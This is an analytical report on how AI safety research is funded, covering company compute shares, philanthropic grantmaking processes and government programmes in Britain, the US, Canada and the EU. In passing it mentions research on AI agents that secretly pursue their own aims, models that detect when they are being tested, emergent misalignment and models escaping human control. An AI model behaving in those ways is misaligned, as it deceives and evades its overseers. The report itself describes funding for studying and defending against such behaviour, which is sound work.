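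Competition puts the most pressure on the second kind because compute is scarce. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts. Rijo notes from the filing that this compute cost significantly more than compute under the company's long-term contracts. When a safety team uses a chip, the company has one fewer for customers or its next model, unless it rents another at the higher price.

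Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, analyses this choice with an economic model. A single company divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. A regulator limits how much service customers may lose and how long new capabilities may be delayed, and tries to make the total risk of catastrophe as small as possible within those limits. The company can find more compute for safety in two places:

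- If it takes compute from customers, they get less service now, but new capabilities arrive on the same dates.
- If it takes compute from capabilities research, safety researchers gain time before each new capability arrives. Customers then wait longer for the better models.

Gan finds that safety research should take compute from customers alone if they would gain more than a certain amount from the finished technology, and from capabilities research as well if they would gain less. In the main calculation, taking compute from customers, and taking more of it early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a more hopeful starting assumption. These percentages depend on assumed values for how quickly safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured, so they are illustrations of the mechanism, not forecasts.

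A regulator sets the terms for Gan's company, but a real company acting alone would lose customers to its rivals in the first case and fall behind them in the second. Anthropic's conduct suggests that this pressure is real. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, pointed out that the company had loosened its main safety pledge in order to compete. Sarah Myers West, the institute's co-director, said that under the original policy Anthropic would stop building systems whose capabilities had exceeded its ability to control them.

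In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Anthropic claims in its share prospectus that it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to speed up its own research. He also concludes that the company won't slow down alone and that it plays down its willingness to accept real costs for safety. A prospectus is written for investors, who may not want to read about such costs, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do in a crisis.

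Anthropic has some legal protection against this pressure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The directors can therefore defend safety spending that earns nothing. However, the duty sets no minimum, and a board that gave safety 1% of the research budget could argue that it had balanced these interests.

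### Whether safety can be separated from the rest

AI companies say that safety is part of how they build models, so a separate budget line would miss most of it. OpenAI made a similar argument when it moved the Superalignment team's members into other groups. The argument has some merit, because training with human feedback serves both safety and capabilities.

People who want to slow AI development face the same difficulty, because they need to know which compute to restrict. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every computing job, classify it and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. They count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. The company would also describe about 30 of its other research projects, drawn at random in proportion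 to their compute, so that readers could judge whether it had classified them honestly.

In one made-up example of a disclosure, 64% of all compute goes to capabilities research, 4% to other research, and another 4% to filters against misuse, which are listed separately. The other research is about 6% of research compute, close to Anthropic's real figure for safety, although the two definitions may differ.

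Dean and Larsen admit that a company under pressure could get around the basic version of their scheme. They think stronger audits could hold the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error could exceed the entire 4% in their example, so the audit would be much better at detecting a large capabilities programme than at measuring a small safety programme.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, concede that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect classification. When in doubt, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research, and they treat work that needs little compute as negligible. Both rules make sense for slowing development, but they would understate support for safety, since much safety research needs little compute.

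Although the companies' reply is a good argument against relying on one exact number, it is a poor argument for publishing nothing. A company could publish a low figure that covers only safety work with no significant benefit to capabilities, and a high figure that also includes mixed projects such as human-feedback training. Anthropic's 6% shows that a developer can at least make an estimate, and outsiders would learn a good deal more from two figures and a list of sample projects.

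### What different shares would mean in dollars

The table assumes that Anthropic spent $10 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026 and shows how much would have gone to safety at three possible shares. One of these, 33%, is close to the one-third that some researchers have proposed. The last column divides the yearly amount by $1.2 million, the approximate cost of one Anthropic employee, as if all the money went to staff.

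| Safety's share | Six months | A year at the same rate | Staff it would pay for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | $100 million | $200 million | about 170 |
| 5% | $500 million | $1 billion | about 830 |
| 33% | $3.3 billion | $6.6 billion | about 5,500 |

At 5%, Anthropic alone could pay for more people than the roughly 600 technical safety researchers McAleese counted worldwide in 2025. At 33%, it could pay for nine times McAleese's count. There aren't that many experienced safety researchers to hire, so Anthropic would have to spend most of the money on compute or move its capabilities researchers to safety work.

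## Philanthropic and company grants to outside researchers

Safety researchers outside the AI companies often depend on grants from a small group of philanthropic funders. Many of these funders publish their grants, so outsiders can estimate philanthropic funding more accurately than company budgets, though the totals are still rough.

McAleese, who made the 2025 headcount, also estimated yearly funding in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025. McAleese added up the grants in the main funders' databases that were meant to reduce risks from advanced AI. In 2023 the largest funder, Open Philanthropy, gave about $46 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave about $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, gave about $4.3 million. About half of the Long-Term Future Fund's money came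 from Open Philanthropy, so McAleese subtracted those payments to avoid counting them twice.

Multi-year grants distort annual totals. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave $11 million for five years of work at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. Counting the whole grant in 2021 overstates funding for that year and understates it for the next four. The Centre for Effective Altruism avoided this problem in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) by adding up what organisations spent each year. It found $1.75 million in 2014 and about $6.6 million in 2016. This method requires a budget from every organisation, which is much harder to get now that there are so many.

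McAleese's best estimate for universities was a very rough $1 million a year, with a range of $220,000 to $64 million, depending on how much ordinary academic research counts as safety research.

### Totals for 2025 and 2026

The newest totals come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) by Manifund, an online platform for charitable grants, which updated it on 1 November. Many of the figures are Manifund's best guesses from public information. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving.

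| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected in 2026, $ million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not known | 100 |
| SFF | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

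Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the total expected for 2026. Even the 2026 total is less than a fifth of the roughly $10 billion Anthropic may have spent on research in the first half of that year.

In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving reports funding of $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, and forecasts over $1 billion for 2026. These figures cover technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and supporting new organisations). It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

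Manifund's higher figure for 2025 is the sum of two public grant lists, one for AI ($324 million) and one for global catastrophic risks ($85 million). Not every grant on the second list need concern AI, so the sum may be too high. On the other hand, the AI list is plainly incomplete, since it comes to less than the $351 million that Coefficient Giving says it committed. Manifund found three large grants from 2026 missing from it:

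- $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation
- more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control AI systems that might be deceptive
- $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety

Together they are worth about as much as all 75 grants the AI list does show for 2026. Coefficient Giving says it publishes many of its grants but makes exceptions, for example when publication could endanger a recipient.

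Other errors inflate the total. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorted SFF's recipients by their websites and found that only 86% of the money went to AI. Some money also appears twice. Coefficient Giving awarded $25.6 million to the training organisation BlueDot Impact in 2025, and BlueDot now makes its own grants, which the table lists separately. Manifund thinks such overlaps don't change the picture much. That seems right, because leaving out BlueDot, Manifund and the three other funds most likely to pass on another funder's money would lower the 2026 total by only 6%.

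The table also excludes some company support. In October 2026 Nvidia committed computing valued at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Mercor, a company that sells AI training data, has promised $5 million for safety research. The table also omits a larger source, the ordinary university money that supported many of the conference papers with no visible tie to a safety funder.

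### How funders choose

At Coefficient Giving, staff look for promising people and organisations themselves, and most grants don't start with an application. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes the usual steps:

1. A staff member, the grant investigator, talks to a possible recipient and writes a short note for senior colleagues.
2. If they agree, the investigator studies the plan, the budget and the likely problems. This usually takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the recipient's time.
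3. The investigator writes a fuller case, and managers decide within a week or two.
4. A partner foundation makes the legal checks and pays. Over 99.5% of the grants that reach this point go through.
5. The investigator checks on progress, often every six months, and makes a new investigation if the recipient wants a renewal.

A few people therefore make the real decision at the third step. *Our Grantmaking So Far*, an older account by Coefficient Giving, also describes a rule that let each programme officer award up to 10% of grants with little more than basic checks, even if senior staff were unlikely to agree. The organisation has since simplified the process further, and in 2026 a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. It approved the grant to the mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation. Its AI teams have 43 grant staff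 and a budget of $1 billion, so each person has to award about $23 million a year on average. The organisation says staff time is now the main limit on its work.

SFF leaves the first judgement to part-time outside experts, called recommenders, and combines their opinions using the S-process (S for simulation). For every application, each recommender draws a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do after the project has received a given amount. A curve might start high and reach zero at $500,000 if the recommender thinks money beyond that would do no good. The recommenders discuss their curves and revise them. According to *SFF-2021-H2 S-process recommendations announcement*, the funders also draw curves to show how much they value letting each recommender decide. The recommenders and the funder can then simulate many ways of delegating the money, according to *SFF-2024 S-Process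 Recommendations Announcement*.

A simplified example shows why this differs from a vote. Suppose a funder has $400,000 and trusts two recommenders equally. They take turns assigning $100,000 to whichever project they think would make best use of it. Their values for a project's first, second and third $100,000 are:

| Project | First recommender | Second recommender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory | 10, 7, 4 | 0, 0, 0 |
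| Training course | 6, 5, 4 | 6, 5, 4 |
| Audit of a model | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 7, 4 |

The first recommender gives $100,000 to the laboratory, and the second gives $100,000 to the audit. On their next turns both repeat their grants, because each values a second payment to the same recipient at 7 and a first payment to the course at 6. The laboratory and the audit get $200,000 each, and the course gets nothing.

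If the funder averaged the two sets of values instead, the course would get $200,000 and the other projects $100,000 each. If the funder trusted the first recommender more and gave that person three of the four turns, the laboratory would get $200,000 and the course and the audit $100,000 each.

*SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* explains that SFF designed the S-Process to favour projects that excite at least one recommender, rather than those that excite every recommender. The risk is that one mistaken recommender can get a bad project funded. The funders also keep the right to make grants that the process didn't endorse.

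The 2026 main round had twelve recommenders and ended in 115 recommended grants worth $63.1 million, more than twice the upper estimate of $28 million. The head of the company that runs the process admitted to confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and said the company had not put forward some applications that evaluators wanted to fund. SFF now consults a panel of outside organisations about grants whose benefits and harms are in dispute, though Manifund notes that the panel's opinions aren't binding. The round closed in April and SFF published the results at the end of September, which is slow compared with Coefficient Giving's fastest decisions.

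### Three cases

The non-profit research organisation FAR.AI secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) says the money will pay for more than 30 researchers, up from 15, a team working on technical questions in AI policy, fellowships for at least 20 people a year, and more workshops. FAR.AI names five main supporters and argues that having several protects its independence. However, their funding overlaps. One of the five, the AI Safety Fund, has received money from two backers of the others, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who started SFF's funding.

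Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 through their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. They and four philanthropic partners contributed just over $10 million. At the rate estimated above for the first half of 2026, Anthropic alone spends that much on research in a little over four hours. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that shared more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. Apollo Research, for example, is building monitors to detect AI agents that secretly pursue their own aims, and SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm.

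The Meridian Institute, an outside body, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum, whose members build the models under study, now manages the fund directly. Manifund reports that the fund has named no new recipients in 2026 and appears to be winding down.

The third case concerns large numbers of AI agents that belong to different owners and deal with one another. Each agent may be safe alone, but together they might collude or cause a sudden market swing. In *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (June 2026), Google DeepMind announced up to $10 million for research on these risks, together with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, the British government's research agency ARIA and Google's charity. Researchers could propose realistic test environments, studies of how groups of agents behave, tests of the systems agents use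 to establish identity and trust, or ways to monitor large numbers of agents.

Awards last one or two years and are worth up to $300,000 for smaller projects and up to $1 million for larger ones. The fund could pay for ten $1 million awards. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists the selection criteria, including "philanthropic fit", which means there is a reason why companies are unlikely to solve the problem for commercial gain. This test should keep charitable money from going to safety work that is profitable. Applications closed in August, and by 1 November the funders had announced no awards.

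### Dependence on a few donors and on AI wealth

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz also provides $29.0 million of SFF's 2026 main round, and Tallinn provides the other $34.1 million. Both men contribute to Lightcone Commons, a new fund that uses a process like SFF's. An applicant rejected by one of these funds can try another, where different people will judge the proposal, but much of the money comes from Moskovitz and Tallinn.

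Some of the donors' wealth is also tied to AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the organisation now called Macroscopic took part.

The collapse of the FTX Future Fund shows how a donor's failure can harm grant recipients. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the fund gave $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022. The cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund went bankrupt that November, and many people who had received grants after mid-August had to return them.

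Funders can also steer research without bad intentions. The call on interacting agents was inspired by three papers by Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation, all partners in the call. Coefficient Giving's programme for new safety organisations automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, so a researcher who studies discrimination by today's systems would need another funder. These choices are reasonable for each funder, but when one funder supplies more than half the money, its priorities can become the field's. This influence may be limited, since most of the 2026 safety papers in the LessWrong conference count had no visible link to these funders.

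The effect on criticism is harder to establish. People who hope for grants from donors with Anthropic shares may hesitate to criticize Anthropic, but there would be no record of this. In October 2026 SFF withdrew a recommended grant because it found the recipient's public statements "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". This shows that a funder may withdraw a grant over public statements, but not that it would do so over criticism of an AI company. Tallinn's published priorities even include liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches, which would restrict the companies.

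Coefficient Giving has responded to these concerns in several ways. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* argues for a wider group of donors, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports over $200 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, about a fifth of its giving to all causes. When it makes charitable investments in AI companies, it now gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that its policy grants won't affect its own wealth. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires grant investigators to list close relationships and financial interests, and lets the legal team remove them from a decision. The policy deals with staff and does little about donors' investments.

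The Astralis Foundation accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. It has well over a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and Manifund expects it to raise about $100 million in 2026. This is good evidence that funding independent of those companies exists, but the amount is a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit.

### Money promised and money granted

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI, may become the second-largest funder. Its announcements mix several stages of giving, which Manifund has tried to separate, partly from reporting by Inside Philanthropy:

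| Stage | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Planned over a year, several programmes (June 2026) | over $1 billion |
| Announced commitments, all programmes (September) | $815 million |
| Approved grant agreements, all programmes (September) | over $750 million |
| Paid out, all programmes (September) | nearly $200 million |
| Grants for "AI resilience" in preparation (June) | over $130 million |
| "AI resilience" grants on a public list (1 November) | none |

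The foundation had paid out less than a quarter of its announced commitments. Most of the money in the table is for other purposes, such as curing diseases, and even "AI resilience" includes biological security and the effects of AI on young people. The $250 million expected for 2026 is therefore much less certain than Coefficient Giving's $1 billion. Researchers cannot apply to the foundation for safety grants.

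Anthropic's founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, and many people in the field expect large gifts from its staff too. Longterm Wiki's *Longview Philanthropy* mentions an estimate of $27–76 billion in likely donations from people connected with Anthropic and sympathetic to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good. The estimate allows for some risk and uses the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. The founders' pledges aren't legally binding, and they don't reserve any money for safety research. There seems to be no public total of what the founders and staff have granted to safety research.

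Coefficient Giving is preparing for a wave of new donations but says it is unclear how much will arrive and when. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which announced a public database of projects seeking money, predicts billions in new donations and says there are too few grant-makers to spend them well. In its first round, grantmaking.ai gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants.

How much money safety research gains depends on the donors' later choices. If they gave away $27 billion at 5% a year, they would give $1.35 billion annually. Putting half of that into safety would bring the field roughly $675 million a year, more than all the funders in Manifund's table gave in 2025, while a tenth would bring it roughly $135 million.

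## Government money for safety and for capabilities

Published government budgets rarely include a line for AI safety research. The nearest figures are for a few institutes and grant programmes. For each of four governments, the table lists one safety figure and a large sum for developing AI, adopting it or using it in science.

| Government | Safety | Period and source of money | Development, adoption or science | Period and source of money |
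| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | £120 million more for the AI Security Institute (2026) | no period given; new | about £2 billion for AI (2025) | four years |
| United States | $20 million for a safety research programme (2023) | two rounds, now over | $5 billion for AI in science (2026) | no period reported; from agencies' budgets |
| Canada | C$50 million for a safety institute (2024) | five years; new | C$2.4 billion AI package, including the institute (2024) | several years; new |
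| European Union | about €9 million for technical help with AI safety (2025) | contracts; new | about €1 billion for adopting AI (2025) | from existing programmes |

Only Canada's two figures come from the same budget, so only they give a meaningful share for safety, about 2%. The figures in each of the other rows cover different years and periods. There seems to be no reliable public figure for safety research alone in China.

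### Britain's October 2026 package

The British government announced a large set of AI measures on 24 October 2026, a few days before its Budget. The government did not give a total, but EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) adds up the individual items to £621 million.

| Item | £ million |
| --- | --- |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative, including £100 million for a new laboratory | 165 |
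| AI Security Institute | 120 |
| Centre that uses AI to find weaknesses in computer systems | 70 |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 |
| Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies | 60 |
| Buying research and development from AI companies | 60 |
| Local AI partnerships | 30 |
| AI Economics Institute, over three years | 23 |
| Chip design academy | 18 |
| AI challenge prize | 15 |

The AI Security Institute is the only recipient whose main job is to study the risks of AI systems. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the £120 million will pay for testing new systems, research and technical standards. The Treasury calls the money additional but does not say how long it will last or how it will be divided among the three tasks. Spread over four years, it would add £30 million a year to the Institute's existing budget. The whole sum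 is about $160 million, less than half of what Anthropic may have spent on computing for safety work in the third quarter of 2026, based on the rough estimate given earlier.

The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes an independent non-profit organisation that will use advanced AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Some of those threats may come from people who misuse AI, and others will be ordinary outbreaks. The laboratory may well save lives, but its first projects won't make any AI system more reliable or easier to control.

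OpenAI has also promised the laboratory £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, access to models and technical help. The Cabinet Office adds these to the government's £100 million for a total of up to £300 million. But credits usually cost the supplier less than their price. At Anthropic's 2025 gross margin, £100 million of credits would cost the company around £60 million.

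The two cyber programmes, worth £130 million together, mostly pay for deploying AI. The National Cyber Shield will use AI agents to protect critical infrastructure, and £25 million of its budget will go to British companies through a challenge fund. Stan (2026) points out in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* that the government has not explained how far these tools will act without human oversight. A programme that the Treasury lists under "AI Security" could therefore create new work for safety researchers.

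Britain has also promised much larger sums to build up its AI industry. Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* describes about £2 billion over four years, including around £1 billion for computing capacity and up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* sets out a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, including £750 million for a national supercomputer.

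Adding these announcements together could count more than £1 billion twice. Government Technology's *UK aims to win AI adoption race* reports that the government announced a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund in March 2026, but this is probably the money it had already promised to the Sovereign AI Unit. Osborne Clarke also mentions £750 million for a supercomputer, which may be the one in the hardware plan. Safety researchers may also use some of the new computers, so this money shouldn't all be counted as capabilities funding.

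### One grant from call to award

The AI Security Institute spends part of its budget on grants to outside researchers. Its £5 million Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. According to the institute's *Grants*, another scheme supports 20 projects on risks to systems that society depends on, such as financial markets and energy grids.

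The largest scheme is the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend and on keeping them under control if they don't. It began in July 2025 with £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026. One of its grants went to Linglong Kong, a researcher at Amii, an AI institute in Canada. Kong is studying emergent misalignment, the effect Betley and colleagues found in their insecure-code experiment, and will test whether a statistical method can correct it through further training while a model is in use.

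The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out the route that applicants had to follow:

1. The call opened on 30 July 2025 and closed on 10 September. Applicants described the problem and their solution in up to 500 words, their planned results in another 500, and their budget in 200.
2. Reviewers judged whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, original and likely to produce something usable, and whether the team could deliver it. The Institute planned to finish this stage in a week.
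3. Shortlisted applicants had four weeks to write a full proposal with the help of a research sponsor, an expert assigned to them.
4. A panel that did not include the applicant's sponsor assessed the full proposal. Each organisation contributing money could also score it by its own criteria.
5. The Institute planned to announce decisions in November.

The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which was about 7% of all applications and almost 60% of those shortlisted. It announced the winners in February 2026, three months after the planned decision date. The average award was about £450,000. At that average, funding the other 41 shortlisted projects would have cost about £18 million more, though some of them may not have deserved it.

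Kong's award was much smaller than the average. Amii (2026) reports $165,000 for one year, presumably in Canadian dollars (a little under £90,000), with an optional second year. Kong also receives specialised computing resources and other support. The money comes from Canada's safety institute through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four Canadian projects on the same terms. They cost C$660,000 in total in the first year, so the C$1 million CIFAR committed would cover a full second year for only two of them.

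When the British government pays a grant directly, the Institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after the researchers report on agreed milestones, and allows one advance payment only in exceptional cases. A university can usually cover salaries until the money arrives, but a new non-profit may find that hard. One such grant funds five researchers at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, to work full-time for two years on models that can detect when they are being tested. The researchers will publish their tools and data for anyone to use.

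The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Amazon's cloud company AWS, Anthropic and several philanthropies among the first backers. AWS offered up to £5 million in computing credits, and private investors offered to put money into companies that sell alignment tools. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, and OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the £27 million total. The total is therefore not all government spending, and the Institute doesn't publish the British taxpayer's share.

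The partners give researchers computing power that few universities could offer. But some partners also build the models that the researchers study. Each funder may score proposals by its own criteria, so companies have some say in which projects their money supports. There is no public evidence that a company has used this influence to block awkward research.

Even a fund for alignment can pay for dual-use research. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford University won a grant to study optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. They want to make the result of training easier to predict and steer. They will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance, which would be useful to anyone who builds AI.

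The scheme's future is uncertain. In February the UK government promised a second round for the summer (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). The AI Security Institute now says that applications are closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, although it expects to offer other academic grants (*The Alignment Project*).

### Safeguarded AI and two new laboratories

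Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes an attempt to give mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. The idea is easiest to follow with an example, such as software that controls a power grid:

1. People, perhaps with help from AI, write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what must never happen, such as a voltage above some limit.
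2. An AI system designs the controller and writes a proof that the controller will meet the specification if the model of the grid is right.
3. A separate program checks the proof. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so engineers need not trust the AI system that wrote it.

The guarantee depends on the first step. If the model of the grid leaves out a way a cable can fail, the grid can still break down even though the proof is correct. ARIA has therefore funded many mathematicians and computer scientists to develop languages for describing uncertain systems precisely.

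Safeguarded AI is safety research in that it tries to make AI dependable. It could also allow uses of AI that are too risky today, making AI more valuable to the companies selling it. ARIA now presents the programme as a way for large numbers of AI agents to check critical infrastructure, and its current call for proposals is about cybersecurity. A budget analyst could reasonably put the £59 million under safety, security or capabilities.

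The UK government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper* announces up to £60 million over six years for two planned university laboratories, along with computing worth tens of millions. The laboratories are meant to make AI cheaper, more reliable and easier to use. By the definitions used so far, work on cost is capabilities research and work on reliability is largely safety research. The government has not divided the £60 million between them, so this funding is also hard to classify.

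### The United States

In 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds a large part of American university research, started a safety research programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Its $20 million came partly from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). NSF excluded projects that would improve safety mainly by raising a system's ordinary performance, which made the programme an unusually clear example of public money for safety alone. Ren and colleagues proposed a similar rule a year later. NSF awarded $10.9 million in the first round. Applications for the second closed in January 2024, and NSF doesn't seem to have held a third.

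In July 2025 the White House called for funding research on alignment and control, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* notes. The White House's plan did not specify an amount.

The federal centre that tests AI models is also small. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Congress allowed up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2024. Britain's latest funding increase for its own institute is about 16 times as much, though it may have to last several years. The American centre mainly evaluates models and develops standards, so university researchers can't rely on it for grants.

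Federal funding for using AI in science is much larger. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a congressional committee that the government would spend $5 billion on it. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that the money will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, and will pay for research awards, scientific datasets and facilities. It supports the Genesis Mission, a White House programme announced in November 2025 without a defined budget.

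Kratsios also said that total federal funding for scientific research would fall in 2027, so the $5 billion is probably not extra money for science as a whole. If agencies must take it from shrinking budgets, other fields will lose grants, and AI safety may too, unless the new programme includes it. Kovac doesn't mention any of the $5 billion being set aside for safety.

The Department of Energy had already opened a $293 million call for AI in science under the Genesis Mission, about 15 times the size of NSF's whole safety programme. Allen and Taufer (2026) point out in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that applicants had only about six weeks to meet the first deadline. Universities with established teams and grant-writing staff can manage that, but a small safety group would find it difficult.

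Ordinary grants have also become harder to win. Allen and Taufer report that NSF's total funding held steady in fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025, while the number of new grants fell by about 20%. The share of proposals funded dropped from 26% to 19%. For a researcher who submits three proposals, each with the average chance of success, the chance of winning at least one grant fell from 59% to 47%.

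The two falls also imply that NSF judged more proposals. The number of grants is the number of proposals multiplied by the share funded:

Change in proposals = 0.80 ÷ (19 ÷ 26) ≈ 1.09

NSF made funding decisions on about 9% more proposals than the year before, though this figure is approximate because of rounding. The increase in proposals and the drop in grants both lowered the chance of success.

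Allen and Taufer think more of the money is going to fewer, larger projects. The figures fit that explanation, but they would look similar if NSF paid for several years of a grant at once instead of one year at a time, because each new grant would then take more from the current budget without the project being any larger. A survey of American universities gives Allen and Taufer's explanation some support. In the latest year it covers, spending at the 90th percentile of computing departments rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles hardly changed.

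These general grants may matter more to safety research than the special programme did, because they probably paid for many of the conference papers with no visible link to a safety funder. A professor who loses one may have to drop a safety project even though no official decided to cut safety research.

Political control over grants adds to the uncertainty. Members of Congress asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that had been held up, and he said he did not know the details. A proposed rule would let political appointees, instead of scientific reviewers, choose which proposals get federal money. Kratsios defended the change as a response to a shortage of groundbreaking ideas and said NSF would still award grants on merit. Thousands of scientists oppose the rule. Under it, safety research could quickly gain or lose funding whenever an administration changed its view of AI.

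### Canada and the European Union

Canada's 2024 budget set aside C$2.4 billion for AI, including C$2 billion for computing and C$50 million for a safety institute. Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, reports that C$27 million goes to a research programme run by CIFAR. That is about 1% of the C$2.4 billion.

The programme's directors planned to start with known and emerging risks and leave aside the possibility that AI much more intelligent than people might threaten human survival. The first ten projects each received C$100,000 for one year, enough to support up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). The four Alignment Project grants, including Kong's, later moved the programme closer to research on controlling advanced systems.

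Other Canadian projects show how broadly a government can define safety. CIFAR's *A year of impact for AI safety in Canada* (2026) highlights a system that helps civil society groups detect disinformation campaigns, work to protect vulnerable users of companion chatbots, and a study of how reliable 11 leading models are. The last two examine AI systems and the harm they can do. A narrow definition would leave out the disinformation project because it mainly uses AI against a problem that people also cause without AI.

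The European Commission's Apply AI Strategy, published in October 2025, directs about €1 billion from existing programmes towards the use of AI in business and public services. That year the Commission's AI Office also sought contractors for about €9 million of technical work on AI safety. The work includes ways to assess whether a model could escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon. It will help officials enforce the EU's AI Act, so it is closer to preparing inspections than to open-ended research.

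The €9 million does not include research grants. The EU's main research programme, Horizon Europe, funds many projects on trustworthy AI, a much broader category than safety. A hospital project could qualify by explaining a model's diagnoses to doctors or by testing whether the model works equally well for men and women. Total funding for trustworthy AI would therefore be a poor measure of how much the EU spends on keeping advanced systems under control, and no official breakdown seems to list that spending separately.

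### How the label changes the share

The British package shows how much these choices matter. Each row below uses the same £621 million and changes only what counts as safety.

| What counts as safety | £ million | Share of the package |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half of the AI Security Institute's money | 60 | 10% |
| All of the Institute's money | 120 | 19% |
| The Institute and the biosecurity laboratory | 220 | 35% |
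| All four security programmes | 415 | 67% |
| Everything | 621 | 100% |

The first row assumes that the Institute spends half of its new money on research and half on testing and standards, but the real split is unknown. Developing a way to detect whether a model is hiding its abilities is research, and other scientists can build on it. Running an established test on each new model is closer to a safety inspection. Governments need both. If they fund only inspections, they won't get better tests when the old ones stop working.

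Counting the £100 million laboratory as safety funding raises safety's share of the package from 19% to 35%, without changing any researcher's funding. If the companies' £200 million in credits is also added to both the safety funding and the package total, the share rises to 51%.

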